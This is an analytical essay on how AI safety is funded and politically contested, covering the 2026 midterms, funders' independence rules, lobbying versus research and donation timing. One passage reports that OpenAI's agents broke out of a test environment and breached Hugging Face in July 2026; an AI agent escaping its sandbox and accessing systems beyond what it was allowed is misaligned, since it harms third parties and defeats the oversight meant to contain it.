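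Voters did care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and local ballot measures went against data centres in 40 of 41 places. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes several Democratic wins partly to anger about data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records of promoting AI, but this would be striking only if Republicans who kept their seats had been noticeably more sceptical of it.

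AI safety groups probably deserve little credit for this mood. Candidates in 136 federal and governors' races ran advertisements attacking big technology companies or AI, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and has an interest in the trend, but the advertisements were real and cost an estimated $60 million. Many linked data centers to the cost of living, whereas the field's own concerns include biological weapons and loss of control. Voters who oppose a nearby data center may not care whether anyone tests AI models.

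Legislators' behavior in the new Congress will be a better test, because committees like these mostly hope to change it by showing that a position attracts money or attack advertisements. Bores's defeat may have led some legislators to avoid AI safety bills, though the November results may have had the opposite effect.

### Who pays the people who check the companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called in two outside groups, METR and Redwood, and three of their researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. Redwood could do the work because of Coefficient's grant. Berger defended the arrangement to the news site Semafor, saying that philanthropy can move faster than government and that nobody should want AI companies to regulate themselves.

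Much of the next round of money will come from shares in AI companies. A writer at The Next Web worried that if those shares fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the need for it grew. The need might not grow, since a crash could mean that the technology had disappointed. Donors can also protect their gifts from a later fall in price by having the shares sold as soon as they donate them. But a group that hires staff in expectation of next year's gifts still depends on the share price.

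Independence is the bigger problem. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to call for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works there and led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Groups had very different rules about this when Transformer asked in March:

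| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says its practice is usually stricter |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refuses corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI and, for now, personal gifts from their employees |
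| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI (a research group) and MIRI | Have published no rule on gifts from the companies' employees |

The missing rules may matter little for MIRI, since few AI company employees are likely to fund it. They matter more for groups that review a company's safety claims or advise governments on those claims. METR's written rule covers executives but not every employee, which is presumably why METR says it is stricter in practice.

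None of these rules deals neatly with intermediaries. An Anthropic engineer can give to a Coefficient fund for AI safety, which can then make a grant to a group that would have refused a donation from the engineer. Pooling the money with other donors' weakens the engineer's influence, but it also makes it harder for the group to know how much of its income depends on the company it is checking. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it.

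Press coverage has the same weakness. Coefficient funds Asterisk and Transformer, and both disclose it. Transformer also runs the tracker behind Gage's election figures, though the tracker uses public filings that anyone can check.

### PauseAI's complaint

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Others in effective altruism argue more broadly that people who own Anthropic shares will naturally favour research that helps companies build AI more safely and avoid funding campaigns to stop them from building it, without anyone ordering them to. Over time, they say, the safety groups that are useful to the company grow, the ones that want to shut it down don't, and legislators mistake the larger groups' views for those of the whole field.

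Elmore's specific charge is unproven. Coefficient dropped MIRI and the Republican-leaning think tanks, and those decisions had no obvious benefit for Anthropic. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Large foundations have preferred moderate professionals to protesters since the 1960s, and this channelling is enough to explain why a cautious funder would turn down a protest group.

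The broader argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Someone could test it over the next five years by comparing the growth of groups that have demanded binding limits on AI companies with that of the rest of the field. If the groups demanding limits grow much more slowly once Anthropic's staff begin giving, the critics will have a good case. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has attacked effective altruism, expects the employees to mostly keep their pledges and would like them to spend the money on improving their own industry. He also thinks companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without rules that bind all of them.

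### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of regulation make nearly the opposite complaint. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture, unlike a funder's capture of an advocacy group, means that rules end up serving the companies they should control, for instance by imposing costs that only the largest can afford.

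Leading the Future makes a similar case. Its supporters think AI will make almost everything cheaper and more plentiful, and that heavy regulation will protect leading companies and help China catch up. They want Congress to replace state AI laws with one federal law because they think start-ups can't hire lawyers to follow fifty different sets of rules.

In February, Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action and said that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It wants transparency rules to cover only the developers of the most powerful models, and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a stronger law. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and went further, saying that governments should have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

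Limiting the rules to the biggest developers addresses the complaint about small start-ups. It does less for a company that is about to catch up with Anthropic and would face the costs when it could least afford them. Anthropic may both believe in the rules and benefit from them, but its motives matter less than whether the rules are good. Leading the Future's donors also own large stakes in AI companies, so financial interests don't settle the argument for either side.

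The order of events suggests that Anthropic's money didn't start the organised opposition. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, Public First followed some months later in response, and Anthropic's first gift came in February 2026. The industry donors were already reacting to state bills such as Wiener's. The gifts did give critics an easy target, much as Soros's spending on prosecutor races did, and the attacks have spread to the donors' beliefs. In October Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post, unrelated to any AI bill, in which Amodei compared the badness of an adult's death with an infant's.

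Anthropic's restrictions on its own giving leave its employees plenty of room to fund politics. Transformer reported that by March they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who favoured AI safety rules. A committee the company set up in April lets employees pool up to $5,000 each a year for candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Super PACs have no such cap, and the ban on political giving covers only the company fund's shares. Most employees will be able to sell their own shares by mid-May 2027, about eighteen months before the next presidential election. Leading the Future, which has just over $20 million left, says it is also preparing for that election.

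## Proposals for spending the coming AI money

Most of the advice on spending AI fortunes dates from the year before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Much of it concerns global health, where money can buy more of something that already works, such as vaccines. Advocates can't buy laws that way, so advice that suits global health may be wrong for advocacy. Nearly all the advice assumes that donors will soon offer more money than good groups can use or funders can assess, though a few writers reject this.

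### Whether there is a problem

In *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* (July 2026), Rachel Glennerster and Leah Rosenzweig of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argue that donors could use organisations that already work on that scale instead of waiting for start-ups. They note that the US government disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025. World Bank trust funds, which donors can reserve for particular programmes, paid out $26.6 billion that year. The International Rescue Committee now treats 600,000 severely malnourished children a year and says it could treat 10 million within five years for $450 million annually.

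Their sample budget doesn't quite support the title because, as they acknowledge, several items are one-time or multi-year costs. Catch-up teaching for every schoolchild who can't read would cost about $3 billion at first, then $600 million a year. They also want to send much of the money through governments, but Nick Allardice cites a worrying experiment from Kenya in *The Absorption Problem*. Researchers randomly assigned a contract-teacher programme to either a charity or the government. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations under the charity but did not detectably rise under the government. The Kenyan result isn't universal, since Glennerster evaluated a government programme of vaccine incentives in Pakistan that worked at very large scale. Still, CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*, from the same series, acknowledges that organisations delivering services are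 hard to expand.

Even if Glennerster and Rosenzweig are right, their answer helps advocates very little. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, could spend $4–5 billion on malaria vaccines by 2030. AI policy has no comparable organisation through which a donor could spend a billion dollars with any confidence about the result.

Other writers think existing groups are enough in the United States too. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026) tell donors to fund proven nonprofits before trying to rebuild the sector. They cite MacKenzie Scott's gifts as evidence that such groups can absorb large sums. Both help run a job-training nonprofit that wants more funding. Scott's recipients were mostly established service groups rather than young lobbying organisations.

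A third group of sceptics doubts that the money will come. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, likens the excitement to a fad diet and predicts that giving will end up near the bottom of the forecasts. A charity could court one AI millionaire for eighteen months, get nothing and lose touch with its other donors. Anthropic's listing has since shown that its staff will be able to sell their shares, but the sceptics' main doubt was about how much rich people give. Most of the staff can't sell yet, so it will be a while before anyone knows how much they will give.

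### Hiring more people to judge grants

AI safety has too few grantmakers whether or not the new fortunes arrive. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that Coefficient Giving, where he works, expected to give around $1 billion for AI work this year from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation alone. He estimated that a new grantmaker would handle more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

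At those rates, spending $1 billion takes only 10 to 33 people. But Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few had applied. Muehlhauser says that when a post stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

Coefficient needs more staff partly because it has changed how it makes grants. Its staff still assess applications and renew old grants, but they now also look for gaps in the field, work out what kind of organisation would fill each one and recruit someone to found it. This work takes far more time per dollar than assessing applications. The change is a reasonable response to the FTX Future Fund's open call, which attracted few of the founders the fund's staff wanted.

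The blogger Scott Alexander wasn't convinced, and named five groups, including METR and the Tarbell Center, that he thought could use an extra $10 million right away. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to investigate groups, and distributes millions of dollars this way. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if this works, and why the fund exists if it doesn't.

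Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. Coefficient's staff may not have had time to look at it again, extra spending there may do less good than Coefficient's other options, or the group may be trying to find other funders. He also doubted some of the fund's grantees because of things he knew about them, and another reader suggested that he share what he knew with the fund.

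His answer explains a lot, but only one part of it, the lack of staff time, is a shortage of people to evaluate grants. A group that wants less of its money to come from Coefficient gains nothing if Coefficient hires more people. The case for more grantmakers also comes from sources with an interest in it. Muehlhauser was recruiting, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, which urges readers to become grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

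### More than one large funder

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) compares the present arrangement to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Jack Lewars, who advises rich donors, tests for this by asking whether another funder could become a group's main supporter if the largest one left. For many of Coefficient's grantees, none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea, a mild form of capture that happens without Coefficient asking for anything.

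Under his plan, donors would enlarge funds that now give away tens of millions of dollars a year, and the very richest, such as Anthropic's co-founders, would start new ones. Some funds would specialise in small early grants and others in very large ones, since the same staff are rarely good at both. He doubts that any big grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. That would limit GiveWell and Coefficient together to about $2.8 billion, far below most forecasts of the new money.

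Lewars admits that new funders would probably poach experienced staff from existing ones and make worse grants at first. He takes more seriously an objection that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If any funder can launch a project alone, a harmful project will go ahead even if only one funder misjudges it.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each funder decides independently, with a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project and a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly rejecting a particular good one.

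| Number of funders | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 15 | 54% | almost 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second and third funders, while the danger keeps growing with each one added. This supports Lewars's preference for a handful of large funders over hundreds, though perhaps a smaller handful than the "fewer than fifteen" he expects. He answers that funders can compare notes before backing anything risky. That would help them avoid harmful projects, but funders who compare notes on everything, or who hire from the same small circle, will tend to reject the same good ones.

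The marriage campaign is a good precedent for him, because Edie Windsor's lawsuit went ahead after leading groups had told her it was the wrong time. The FTX Future Fund is a warning, because its roughly one hundred regrantors were all spending from one account. Seven foundations set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders would have a milder version of that weakness, because a fall in Anthropic's share price would hit all of them at the same time, however much they disagreed with each other.

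### Moving gifts from research to lobbying

The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*. The essay urges individual donors to switch from research charities to lobbying groups, because most other donors can't or won't fund them. Private foundations face awkward rules when they give to a 501(c)(4), and Coefficient worries about its reputation.

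The essay calculates how much donors lose in tax deductions by switching from research to lobbying. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, the first 0.5 per cent of income given away, here $25,000, earns no deduction. The other $975,000 saves tax at 35 per cent, or $341,250, so the gift really costs $658,750. The donor could give a lobbying group $658,750 for the same personal cost. Switching is worthwhile if a dollar of lobbying does at least one and a half times as much good as a dollar of research. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction either way, so they lose nothing by switching.

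Lobbying has to clear a much higher bar for Anthropic's employees, who have the most to give. According to the essay, lobbying groups mostly can't use company matching. If Anthropic's three-for-one match for longer-serving staff covers only charities, a dollar of lobbying has to do about six times as much good as a dollar of charitable work to be the better choice, before counting the different tax treatment of shares.

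Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety donations, objected that the essay should have distinguished groups by whether they do research or advocacy. Some advocacy groups, such as PauseAI US, are charities that also struggle to raise money, he argued. Lobbying is also hard for outsiders to assess. The essay's author largely accepted the first point but thought 501(c)(4) groups were still the most neglected. Both could be right, and a donor who wants a tax deduction can fund an advocacy charity.

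The proposal is meant to prevent the trouble the Minnesota Freedom Fund had when it went from paying bail to working to change the law, with mostly charitable money to spend.

The main counterargument is Allardice's warning that big political spending mobilises opponents. The 2026 elections support his warning, although much of the spending that provoked opponents came from the industry itself. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on candidates. One of the donors, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he started giving after seeing how much the industry-backed network Leading the Future was raising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to that network, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff.

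Safety money has drawn opposition too. Besides the attacks from Trump's allies, some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance could help elect Republicans by opposing Democratic candidates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. But all of these were reactions to election spending, which is more visible to voters and rivals than meetings with legislators. The warning therefore probably applies less to lobbying than to super PACs, which the essay suggests may be an even better use of money.

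New lobbying money may do the most good in conservative groups, which Coefficient has largely stopped funding. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. But the morning after the election he expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats, and an AI law would need 60, as Leading the Future pointed out before the vote. A bill would therefore need votes from several Republican senators, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

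### Giving early or holding back

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project that watches for new pandemics, was deciding whether to donate more than his usual half of his income. He imagined that he had $200,000 to add to other donors' gifts to his favourite charity, and that those gifts would total $1 million that year and $10 million the next, after Anthropic's staff had sold shares.

| The charity's income, $ million | This year | Next year |
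|---|---|---|
| Kaufman gives it all now | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| Kaufman splits it evenly | 1.1 | 10.1 |

The two plans differ by $100,000, which adds 9 per cent to the charity's budget this year or 1 per cent next year. Giving early also lets a group hire and train people so it can use the larger sums when they come. Kaufman knew that Anthropic might fail or its staff might prefer other causes.

His reasoning holds even if the surge is quite uncertain. Suppose that each 10 per cent added to a charity's budget does about the same amount of good, whatever the budget's size. If the surge never comes and other donors give $1 million again, splitting the money does only slightly more good than giving it all early. On these assumptions, giving everything early is the better bet if the surge has more than about a 10 per cent chance of reaching that charity. The argument fails for groups the surge will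 probably miss, such as PauseAI US if Elmore is right about who funds it.

Kaufman's example relies on smoothing donations over time, because a charity usually gets more from steady funding than from large swings. By the same logic, the newly rich should spread their giving over many years. People who expect AI to change quickly reply that later donations may come too late. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money could take years to spend while AI that transforms society approaches. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the same expectation partly explains Coefficient's larger commitment to GiveWell, and donors with millions to give should now fund the capacity to use next year's money.

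Fast change is also a reason to keep some money in reserve, because nobody knows in advance which emergencies will matter. Redwood's large grant, for instance, let it help OpenAI after the July breakout.

Who holds the reserve therefore matters. *When EA meets grassroots philanthropy* quotes someone who lists the places where money can stall between a donor's shares and a project, including donor-advised funds and slow intermediaries. Allardice thinks endowments are only a little better than leaving the money invested, and he told Dimagi that the newly wealthy should give away a tenth of their net worth in the first year. A donor can give quickly and let the group spend at its own pace, as Scott does. The group then has its own reserve in case funding drops suddenly, and it keeps the money even if the donor changes course and funds something else, as Bill Gates did with Breakthrough Energy's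 policy team.

Global health donors could also promise money now and pay only for success. In a later CGD post, Rosenzweig describes a $1.5 billion commitment, launched in 2009, to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Her team has designed $10–12 billion of similar commitments. Paying for success would be hard in advocacy, because many groups claim credit for every law and nobody can verify who caused it.

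### Protecting independence

Critics who expect Anthropic money to favour research over campaigns against the company want a barrier between donors and groups. The simplest is to refuse gifts from AI companies and their staff, as METR and the Tarbell Center already do to different degrees. This guards against capture of the kind Francis described at the NAACP, but not against channelling. A group that turns down the field's biggest new source of money will usually grow more slowly than one that accepts it, so if only the most scrupulous groups adopt strict rules, the field as a whole could become less independent.

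Pooled funds avoid that penalty because donors give up their say over who receives the money. A fund could also publish the share of its income that comes from each company's staff. If 60 per cent came from Anthropic employees, a reviewer with a $5 million grant from the fund, and anyone relying on the review, would know that about $3 million of the grant came from those employees. But if most employees chose the same pool, its managers would have the kind of power that Lewars wants to break up.

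The third idea is to cap the share of a group's income that any one donor may provide. The 1969 rules on foundation-funded voter registration already set such a cap at 25 per cent. In AI safety, a cap that strict would be ruinous at present. If a group with a $10 million budget received $8 million from Coefficient and $2 million from others, a 25 per cent cap would limit Coefficient to about $670,000, cutting the budget to $2.7 million. Even a 50 per cent cap would cut it to $4 million. A cap could work if it tightened gradually as other large funders appeared, but imposing one before then would cause the funding cliff it was meant to prevent.
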